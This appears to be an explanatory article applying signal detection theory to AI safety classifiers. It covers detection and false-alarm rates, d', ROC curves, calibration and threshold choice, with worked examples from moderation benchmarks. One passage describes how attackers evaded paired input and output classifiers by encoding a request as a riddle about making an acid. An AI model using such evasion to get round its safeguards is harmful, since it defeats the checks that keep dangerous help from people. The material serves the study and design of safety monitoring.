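# Signal detection theory and AI safety classifiers: when moving the threshold is enough and when harmful and benign scores must be better separated

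## What does a safety classifier's score do, and why do harmful and benign items overlap?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s for problems like radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip on the screen is an aircraft. Psychologists soon applied it to human perception, and physicians later applied it to diagnosis. The theory separates two reasons a detector makes mistakes. Its evidence may distinguish the two cases poorly, or it may require too little or too much evidence for the task before answering "yes".

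AI companies now use safety classifiers to detect harmful traffic. A safety classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the chatbot or agent it guards, that gives each item a score. A higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful, and the system flags items that score above a chosen threshold. Some harmful items score below the threshold and some harmless ones score above it, so the company will eventually have to decide what to do about these errors.

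### What the classifier reads

The simplest kind of safety classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers. A second kind reads the answer. Anthropic used to run one of each, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around the pair. In one illustrative example, the user poses a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid. The model's reply looks like nature poetry on its own, but when it is read with the request, which contains the clues, it is plainly about making an acid. The paper replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as the main model produces it and takes the request into account.

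A classifier can take a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long list of internal numbers the model computes for each word or word fragment as it processes a conversation. One such classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

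The safety checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the memory of earlier chats, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A request can therefore be blocked because of something the user never typed.

### What a flag triggers

Companies can refuse a flagged request or respond in several milder ways. As of September 2026, a flagged biology request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and a flagged request about offensive hacking goes to Opus 4.8. If users turn off this handover, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message and try again. The classifier can also block an answer partway through.

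In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a flag from the first classifier sends the exchange to a second classifier, which uses more compute and is the only one that can refuse. Users wouldn't notice the first flag. In one version, about a tenth of all traffic went to the second classifier, which would be an intolerable share if every flag meant a refusal.

A flag can also trigger human review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check an agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior. When a classifier pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI concedes that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

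How much a mistaken flag matters depends a lot on which of these follows. An unneeded second check uses a little computing. A handover can do more harm than it appears to. For example, DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

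### Four outcomes and three rates

The cut-off is the threshold. Once it is in place, each item is either harmful or benign, and the system either flags it or lets it through, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
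| Benign | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 (correct rejections) | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. It is also called the hit rate, recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, F, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of benign items that the system flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 0.01. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 out of 10,000, which also happens to be 0.01.

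Neither H nor F means much without the other. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, later sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but someone with total amnesia could get it too by always answering yes. The test must also include new faces to show whether the person remembers the old ones. Similarly, a classifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 1, even if it can't tell harmful items from benign ones.

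Overall accuracy is misleading when harmful requests are rare. The classifier in the table gets 9,881 of 10,000 requests right, or 98.8%. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 9,900 right, or 99%, while catching no harmful requests.

The share of flags that are mistaken also depends on the base rate, the proportion of requests that are harmful. This classifier flags only 1% of benign requests, but 99 of its 179 flags are mistaken because benign requests are so common. If half the requests were harmful and H and F stayed the same, only about 1% of its flags would be mistaken. A high share of mistaken flags may therefore be due to the traffic as much as the classifier.

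In live use, a company can count its classifier's flags, but it cannot fill in the full table because it does not know how many of the unflagged items were harmful. It has to estimate H and F on test sets labelled by people or other models. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system silently alongside production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first published generation.

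As long as nearly all traffic is benign, a flag rate that low limits the false-alarm rate F, which would barely exceed 0.05% even if every flag were a mistake. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, so to learn about those the researchers had people deliberately attack the system for more than 1,700 hours.

### Why the scores overlap

A threshold can avoid all errors only if every harmful item outscores every benign one, and real evidence rarely separates two groups so cleanly. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified version, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must therefore come from a diseased eye, and a reading of 5 from a healthy one. But a reading between 10 and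 40 could come from either, so a threshold anywhere in that range will misclassify some patients.

Moving the threshold then reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In another of their examples, a radiologist calls for further tests whenever the estimated probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. This catches 80 of every 100 cancers but also sends 20 of every 100 healthy women for tests. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers but sends 50 of every 100 healthy women for tests.

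For safety classifiers the overlap has at least three sources, which call for different remedies:

1. **The classifier has not learned a distinction that is there in the text.** A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop is using a violent word for a dull chore. Any competent reader can see this from the sentence itself, but a crude classifier may react to the verb. Probes can go wrong in a similar way: one word with a freakishly high activation can be enough to flag a whole harmless passage unless the designers average the score over neighbouring words.

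2. **The text does not contain what one would need to know.** Making a live vaccine means growing the very pathogen that the vaccine is meant to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both cases to explain why helpful and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. A vaccine developer and someone with worse intentions could send the same question, word for word, and a classifier that sees only the question must give both the same score.

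3. **People disagree about the label.** A hobbyist asks how a pin-tumbler lock works and how one would pick it. One reviewer marks this as harmless, since locksport is a legal pastime in many places and the library has books on it. Another marks it as help with burglary. Both have read the same words and know the same facts about the sender. What they disagree about is where the line should run, and no score can match both of them.

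The boundaries between these causes of overlap are not sharp, because whether information is missing depends on what the classifier reads. For the riddle about winter's breath, a classifier that reads only the answer lacks the necessary information. One that also reads the request has that information but may still have to learn how to use it.

Developers sometimes draw the boundary wide enough to block benign requests along with harmful ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users. Some of the resulting false alarms came from a deliberate safety margin and would have occurred even if the classifier had understood every request perfectly.

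Classifying requests is also harder than diagnosing eye disease in one respect, because people who want dangerous help disguise their requests as ordinary research. If the disguise works, harmful requests get lower scores, in the same range as benign ones. The overlap may therefore be greater today than it was on last year's test set.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics grew out of statistical decision theory, the study of how best to choose under uncertainty when some errors are worse than others. Landy, in a handbook chapter also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the mathematics to two 1954 papers, one by Peterson and colleagues and one by Van Meter and Middleton. Much of the early work took place in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to *Acoustics Today* (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote about ideal signal detectors there,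 and Wilson Tanner saw that the same ideas might describe a person trying to hear a faint tone.

Experimenters had long known that some people say "yes, I heard it" more freely than others, and had tried to correct for this by adjusting the hit rate with rough formulas. Signal detection theory instead treated hits and false alarms together. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, tested the theory in two experiments on vision and found that observers tended towards the behaviour that would maximize their expected gain. David Green, then a graduate student in the Michigan group, later wrote the standard book on the theory with John Swets (1966). The theory's main tool is the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It came into use in medicine in the 1970s and 1980s, and Wixted notes that it is now standard in machine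 learning too.

Signal detection theory is easy to apply to new problems because it makes few assumptions. In Landy's example, someone on a foggy street hears what may be footsteps, half sees an outline, and has to decide whether a person is coming. The theory assumes that all this evidence reduces to one number, that the number tends to be higher when somebody is there, and that the answer is "yes" when the number passes some criterion. These assumptions can apply beyond hearing and sight. A safety classifier fits them more literally than a person does, because psychologists have to infer the inner number from a person's answers, whereas an engineer can print the classifier's score for every item and see how the harmful and benign scores are distributed. The engineer still has to check against data whether those distributions have the convenient shape that the simplest version of the theory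 assumes.

Swets and colleagues distinguish two ways of improving any yes-or-no diagnosis. One is to get better evidence, so that the two groups overlap less. The other is to keep the same evidence and set the threshold that best suits the base rate and the seriousness of each kind of error. The classifier in the table interrupted 99 people with legitimate business and let 20 harmful requests through. Raising its threshold requires changing only one number and would spare some of the 99, but more than 20 harmful requests would very probably get through. A better score could reduce both kinds of error at once, but it requires new training data or information the classifier doesn't currently receive, and for some requests it may not be possible.

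## How does the equal-variance model separate discrimination from willingness to flag?

A classifier that catches more harmful requests than it did last month may have become better at recognising them, or it may be flagging more of everything. To distinguish these possibilities, the equal-variance model, the simplest version of signal detection theory, converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into two numbers. d' (read "d-prime") measures how far apart the harmful and benign scores lie, and the criterion c measures how readily the system flags.

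Poor discrimination and too little willingness to flag need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults but have become less willing to reject items. Remedies that work for this would fail if their ability to see faults were declining.

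### Two bell curves and a threshold

The model assumes that benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that harmful scores have a higher mean. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change which items pass the threshold, as long as the threshold moves with it, so we can set the benign mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The harmful mean is then d', the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If d' is 0, the two distributions are identical and the score can't distinguish harmful items from benign ones.

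The derivation uses two functions. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x, so Φ(−1.64) is about 0.05. Its inverse, z, gives the point below which a given share lies, so z(0.05) is about −1.64.

Call the threshold t. The false-alarm rate F is the share of benign scores above t, and because the bell curve is symmetric, this equals the share below −t:

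F = Φ(−t), and therefore t = −z(F).

The harmful curve is the same curve moved d' to the right, so the detection rate is

H = Φ(d' − t) = Φ(d' + z(F)).

Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d' + z(F), or

d' = z(H) − z(F).

The criterion is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two means, which lies at d'/2:

c = t − d'/2 = −z(F) − ½[z(H) − z(F)] = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

When c is 0, the system misses harmful items at the same rate as it wrongly flags benign ones. It flags more readily when c is negative and less readily when c is positive. Some authors measure the criterion from a different point, such as Landy, who uses the benign mean. A worked example in Landy's chapter therefore has a criterion of 0.385, which would be −0.20 under the midpoint definition.

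In the breast-cancer example from Swets and colleagues, the radiologist's 5% threshold (H = 0.80, F = 0.20) gives a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0. Lowering the threshold to 2% (H = 0.95, F = 0.50) gives a d' of 1.64 and a c of −0.82. The X-rays are no more informative at the lower threshold, so d' hardly changes. c falls because the radiologist is much readier to order tests.

The invented classifier with 10,000 requests (H = 0.80, F = 0.01) has a d' of 3.17 and a c of 0.74. Suppose its operator raises the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls by half, to 0.5%. The formula predicts that the detection rate would drop from 80% to Φ(3.17 − 2.58), or about 72%. About 50 fewer people would be interrupted unnecessarily, and about eight more harmful requests would get through.

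### The ROC curve and the area under it

The equation H = Φ(d' + z(F)) describes the ROC curve. With a very high threshold, the system flags nothing and both rates are 0. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the system flags everything and both are 1. When d' is 0, the curve is the diagonal. As d' grows, the curve bows further towards the top left corner, where the system would catch all the harm with no false alarms. Moving the threshold only moves the system along its current curve, so the developer has to increase d' to reach a better one.

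If both axes show z-values instead of rates, the curve becomes a straight line, z(H) = z(F) + d', with a slope of 1. Landy explains that the slope is 1 because moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the benign scores also moves it by one standard deviation of the harmful scores. This holds only if the two standard deviations are equal. If harmful scores were more spread out than benign ones, the slope would be below 1.

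People often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, the AUC, which equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one. This is because the area consists of thin horizontal strips, one for each harmful item. Each strip runs from the curve to the right-hand edge, and its length is the share of benign items that score below that harmful item. Adding up the strips' areas therefore gives the average chance that a harmful item outscores a benign one. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, state the same result for scores of any distribution, with ties counting as half a win.

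In the equal-variance model this chance has a simple formula. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has a mean of d' and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is

AUC = Φ(d'/√2).

The table gives the detection rate that the model predicts at three false-alarm rates:

| d' | AUC | Detection at 10% false alarms | Detection at 1% | Detection at 0.1% |
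|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99.7% | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 97% |

Under the equal-variance model, a classifier with a d' of 3 has an AUC of 0.983, but it would miss more than half of harmful items if its operator allowed only one false alarm per thousand benign items. Raising d' to 4 adds just 0.015 to the AUC but increases detection at that limit from 46% to 82%. The AUC changes so little because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, including rates like 60% that no company would accept. For a limit as strict as the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues used, the last column matters far more than the AUC.

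An AUC below 0.5 corresponds to a negative d', which means that the items a classifier should flag tend to score lower than those it shouldn't. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports an example from a pilot study in which four commercial language models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. All four look similarly poor from their answers alone, but their confidence ratings differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so much of its failure came from being too reluctant to answer "AI", and a lower threshold would have helped. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. Laubrock points out that a bias towards answering "human" shifts the criterion for all texts equally, so it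 can't make human texts look more artificial than AI ones. Lowering that model's threshold would have raised its false-alarm rate on human messages faster than its hit rate on AI messages.

### A worked example: thirteen moderators on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and purpose-built safety classifiers on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The general-purpose models chose between option A, to flag the content, and option B, to leave it alone. For most of these models, Hu also recorded the probability of each letter. The probability of A can serve as a score, and choosing the more likely letter amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

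Hu reports false-alarm and miss rates, from which d' and c follow. Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of harmful items, so H is 0.925 and z(H) is 1.44. It flagged 27.2% of benign items, so z(F) is −0.61. Its d' is therefore 1.44 + 0.61 = 2.05, and its c is −½(1.44 − 0.61), or about −0.42. The same arithmetic for seven of the models gives:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
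| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 80.6% | 2.16 | +0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 92.5% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 79.2% | 1.79 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 73.9% | 1.67 | +0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 89.8% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 45.9% | 1.19 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 92.3% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini differ mostly in their criterion. Gemma flags nearly three times as many benign items and misses fewer than half as many harmful ones, but their d' values differ by only about 0.1, which sampling error could easily produce with some 700 items of each kind. If Gemma's threshold rose until it flagged only 9.7% of benign items, it would detect about 77% of harmful ones under the equal-variance model, close to the 81% that gpt-5.4-mini achieved.

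Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also flags too much, but raising its threshold would not be enough because its d' is only 0.40. It now catches 92% of harmful items, mainly because it flags nearly everything. The equal-variance model predicts that it would catch only 18% if the threshold were raised until the false-alarm rate fell to 9.7%.

OLMo-2-7B misses many harmful items, which Hu attributes to a strong tendency to answer "safe". Its criterion of +0.70 supports this explanation, but its d' is also low. Even with a threshold low enough to match Gemma's false-alarm rate, OLMo would catch only about 72% of harmful items, compared with Gemma's 92.5%.

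The same calculation helps interpret Hu's comparison with purpose-built safety classifiers. On the six benchmarks in that comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 4.8% of benign items, compared with an average of 32.9% for the general-purpose models. It also missed 34.5% of harmful items. These two rates give it a d' of 2.06, and Gemma's d' on the same benchmarks is 2.02. Llama Guard 3 therefore seems to be no better than Gemma at distinguishing harmful items from benign ones, and it has far fewer false alarms because its threshold for flagging is higher.

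A low d' describes a model's answers under one set-up, and the model may be capable of better ones. Hu swapped the answer letters so that A meant "leave it alone" and B meant "flag". On WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful and benign prompts, some of them disguised attacks, Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 36% and its miss rate fell from 21% to 12%. Moving the threshold alone can't lower both rates. Llama's discrimination had improved, with d' rising from 0.34 to 1.53. The same swap mostly moved Gemma's criterion, with c going from −0.25 to +0.52 and d' only from 1.85 to 2.08. Gemma's false alarms fell from 25% to 6%, but its misses rose from 12% to 30%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason before it answers, reached a d' of 1.79 with the original letters.

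All the rates in the table are averages over seven different benchmarks, and a d' calculated from averaged rates can be misleading. A classifier could have a d' of 2 on each of two benchmarks, but a c of +1 on the first and −1 on the second. Its detection rates would be 50% and 97.7%, and its false-alarm rates 2.3% and 50%. The average detection rate would be 73.9% and the average false-alarm rate 26.1%, which give a d' of only 1.28. Averaging makes the shift in criterion between benchmarks look like poor discrimination.

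Gemma's criterion shifts in this way. On ToxiChat, a set of possibly offensive dialogue, it flagged 7% of benign items and missed 13% of harmful ones, for a c of +0.18. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, it flagged 33% and missed 2%, for a c of −0.81. Its d' also varies, from about 1.5 on BeaverTails, which covers many kinds of harm, to 2.6 on ToxiChat, excluding one benchmark on which it missed nothing. Pooling may therefore have lowered some of the values in the table. Pooling doesn't explain Llama's result, because Llama's d' is below 1 on all seven benchmarks.

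### Changing the scale of the score

Raw classifier scores often run from 0 to 1, so they can't exactly follow the model's bell curves, which have no upper or lower limit. This matters less than it might seem because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose an engineer replaces every score s with T(s), where T is any strictly increasing function, so a higher old score always becomes a higher new one. For any threshold t on the old scale, an item scores above t exactly when its new score is above T(t). The threshold T(t) therefore flags the same items and gives the same H and F, so every point on the old ROC curve is also on the new one.

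Every threshold on the new scale also has a matching threshold on the old scale that flags the same items. If the new threshold leaves some items unflagged, the matching threshold is the highest old score among them, because T preserves the order and the flagged items are therefore exactly those with higher old scores. If the new threshold flags everything, any old threshold below the lowest score works. The two curves therefore have the same points and the same AUC.

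The equal-variance model therefore requires only that some strictly increasing function would turn both sets of scores into bell curves with equal standard deviations. The raw scores don't have to follow bell curves themselves. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) describes the same kind of assumption, without the equal standard deviations, as typical in medical testing. We can calculate z(H) − z(F) without finding the function, because it uses only the hit and false-alarm rates. Dividing the difference between the average harmful and benign scores by the standard deviation is less reliable, because the result changes when the scale is stretched unevenly.

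One common use of such a function is to improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a set of items a 0.8 probability of harm, about 80% of them are harmful. Hu measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, sorting each model's answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reports a similar tendency in nine purpose-built safety classifiers.

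The usual fix is temperature scaling, which converts a probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T called the temperature, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. For Gemma the best temperature was about 6.2, which turns a stated probability of 0.99 into 0.68.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model, and for Mistral it fell from 0.198 to 0.035. Dividing log-odds by a positive temperature doesn't change their sign, so every item stayed on the same side of 0.5 and no verdicts changed. Mistral still flagged 40% of benign content. The items also stayed in the same order, so the ROC curve didn't change.

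Studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, have found the same thing. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut one detector's calibration error from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but the detector flagged 38.25% of the hardest benign items both before and after scaling. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), the Prompt Guard detector assigned an average attack probability of about 1% to the attacks it missed. Scaling made these probabilities less extreme, but the detector still missed the attacks at the fixed threshold of 0.5.

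So a well-calibrated model can still be poor at detection. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error and by far the highest miss rate. Conversely, Gneiting and Walz note that ROC curves measure only the potential value of a score. A classifier with a d' of 4 could still do badly in use if its operator put the threshold in the wrong place.

If an engineer rescales the scores but keeps the same numerical threshold, the operating point will usually move. A threshold of 0.9 on Gemma's rescaled probabilities corresponds to about 0.999999 on the original ones, so the system would flag far less than before. The exception is a threshold of 0.5, which temperature scaling leaves in place. Calibration also depends on the base rate. About half of Hu's items are harmful, and probabilities that are accurate for that mixture would greatly overstate the chance that a request is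 harmful in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

### Detection rates of 100% and false-alarm rates of zero

The formula for d' gives no finite value when a classifier catches every harmful item in a test or flags no benign ones, because z(1) is plus infinity and z(0) is minus infinity. A perfect result on 100 harmful items doesn't show that the true detection rate is 100%, because the classifier might well have missed something in a larger test.

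Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common corrections. The first changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of harmful items for the hit rate and the number of benign items for the false-alarm rate. The second, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of harmful and benign items. Its advocates apply it to all results, extreme or not, so that every classifier is treated the same way.

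Gemma's results on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, need a correction because it flagged all 100 harmful prompts. It also flagged 34 of the 100 benign ones. The log-linear correction changes these rates to 100.5/101 and 34.5/101, which gives a d' of 2.99. The other method gives the same value to two decimal places.

The number of items matters more here than the choice of correction. If Gemma had caught 1,000 of 1,000 harmful items and flagged 340 of 1,000 benign ones, the log-linear d' would be 3.70. The rates would be the same, so the difference in d' comes entirely from the size of the test. After a perfect result, a corrected d' is best treated as a rough lower estimate.

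Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two methods by simulating thousands of experiments with a known d'. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate, and its average estimate was always too low, while the method that changes only extreme rates could err in either direction. The errors could be large when the simulated observer said yes very often. With a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the method that changes only extreme rates gave an average estimate of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the log-linear correction to calculate d' for language models' refusals.

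No correction helps much when both rates are extreme. On Ethics, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, Llama's detection and false-alarm rates both round to 100%. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers would set d' to 0 when both rates are exactly 1. This makes sense for the answers as given, because a model that flags everything has shown no ability to discriminate. Its underlying scores might still carry some information, but only a higher threshold would reveal it.

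### Why one operating point cannot test the model

A single threshold yields two numbers, H and F, and the model has two adjustable quantities, d' and c, so some pair of values will fit any result perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the scores have the assumed shape, just as a straight line through two points is no evidence that the points came from a line. Selker and colleagues (2019) note that adding a third quantity, the ratio of the two variances, makes the problem worse, because nobody can estimate three quantities from two numbers.

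Whether the variances are equal matters whenever someone uses one measured point to predict another. If Gemma's harmful and benign scores have equal standard deviations, its result implies a detection rate of 39% at 1% false alarms. If the standard deviation of the harmful scores is 1.25 times that of the benign scores, the same result implies 52%. If it is 0.8 times as large, the result implies 24%. All three versions pass through the point that Hu measured. The predictions for Gemma, Llama and OLMo at other false-alarm rates depend on the equal-variance assumption, and they become less reliable further from the measured rates.

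Testing the equal-variance model requires several operating points for the same classifier on the same items. Psychologists often get them by asking for a confidence rating instead of a plain yes or no. With five ratings from "sure it's absent" to "sure it's present", the experimenter can draw the line between yes and no in four places and get four pairs of H and F. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the same method to language models, treating each confidence level as an additional criterion. This is easier with a safety classifier, because an engineer can apply almost any threshold to its scores without running it again. If the model is right, plotting z(H) against z(F) will give points close to a straight line with a slope of 1.

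## Where should the threshold go, and can any threshold meet the target?

An operator who knows a classifier's d' still has to choose a threshold. The best choice depends on how rare harmful items are and how bad each kind of error is, and one of these can favor a higher threshold while the other favors a lower one. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Very few bags contain a bomb, so screeners have reason to demand strong evidence before searching one. But a missed bomb could be a disaster, while an unnecessary search merely annoys a passenger, so they also have reason to search on weak evidence.

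### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let p be the base rate, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful item through and C_FA the cost of flagging a benign one, each compared with making the right decision about the same item. If the system flags an item with score x, the expected cost is C_FA × P(benign | x). If it lets the item through, the expected cost is C_miss × P(harmful | x). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

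P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x) > C_FA / C_miss.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score x is among harmful items than among benign ones. The rule becomes: flag when

likelihood ratio > β = [(1 − p)/p] × (C_FA / C_miss).

In the equal-variance model, with the benign mean at 0, the likelihood ratio is exp(−(x − d')²/2) divided by exp(−x²/2). Its logarithm simplifies to d'(x − d'/2). Setting this equal to ln β gives the best threshold:

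t = d'/2 + ln β / d'.

The best criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the two means (d'/2), is ln β / d'. Because ln β is the sum of a term for the base rate and a term for how bad each kind of error is, rare harm pushes the threshold up, especially bad misses push it down, and the two shifts add. Landy reports that people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, whereas an engineer can set a classifier's threshold directly to the calculated value.

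In terms of probability, the rule is to flag an item when its probability of harm exceeds C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss). The radiologist who orders more tests once the chance of cancer reaches 5% is acting as if a missed cancer were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test. With a 2% threshold, it would be 49 times as bad.

Suppose that d' is 3, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the company considers a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm. Then β is 999/100, or about 10, and ln β is 2.30. The best threshold lies 2.30/3 = 0.77 standard deviations above the midpoint, which is 2.27 above the benign mean. This gives

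F = Φ(−2.27) = 1.2% and H = Φ(3 − 2.27) = 77%.

Out of a million requests, the system would catch about 768 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 11,700 benign ones. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

That is 15 false alarms for every hit, but the threshold is not too low given how the company weighs misses against false alarms. Right at the threshold, about 100 requests are benign for each harmful one. Raising it slightly would therefore avoid about 100 false alarms for each extra miss, and the company considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms.

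The best threshold depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, the best threshold would flag 72 benign requests in a million but catch 21% of the harmful ones. This threshold also minimises the overall error rate, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes as the classical measure of a classifier's risk. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would catch 99% of harmful requests and flag 23% of benign ones. A false alarm that only triggers a second check does less harm than one that leads to a refusal, which lowers β and therefore the threshold.

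A misplaced threshold wastes more of a good classifier's ability than of a poor one's. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) applies the same formula to selecting airline passengers for quicker screening. When both groups are equally common and both errors equally costly, the best threshold has an error rate of 7% if d' is 3 and 31% if d' is 1. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation raises these rates to about 16% and 38%. The US agency that screens passengers selects partly at random, so that attackers can't count on a good risk score. According to the paper, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubles the expected cost at a d' of 3.

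### What share of flags are correct?

The share of flags that are correct is

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

The ratio of correct flags to mistaken ones is therefore p/(1 − p) multiplied by H/F. When harm is rare, p/(1 − p) is tiny, so most flags will be correct only if F is tiny too.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, works this out for a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Catching only 70% of the break-in records would lower the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. But if the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other records, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is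 the limiting factor for such systems. Raising H from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio of correct to false alarms by only 1.4, while F can fall by a factor of 10 or 100, which raises the ratio by the same factor.

This matters most when people have to act on the flags. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

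However, the share of correct flags isn't a good guide to where the threshold should go. If the base rate in the worked case fell to one in 10,000 and a miss became 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β would stay at about 10, so the best threshold, H and F would stay the same. But only 0.65% of flags would be correct, compared with 6% before.

### False-alarm budgets and Youden's rule

The harm from a miss is hard to quantify when it might involve a biological weapon. An operator can avoid having to quantify it by setting a maximum false-alarm rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and then catching as much harm as it can within that limit.

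The approach comes from the theory of statistical tests. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, treated a test as a rule of behaviour that would keep a scientist from being wrong too often in the long run. Such a rule might, for example, reject a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times. They compared the choice between the two kinds of error to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control and minimise the risks, but that how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator."

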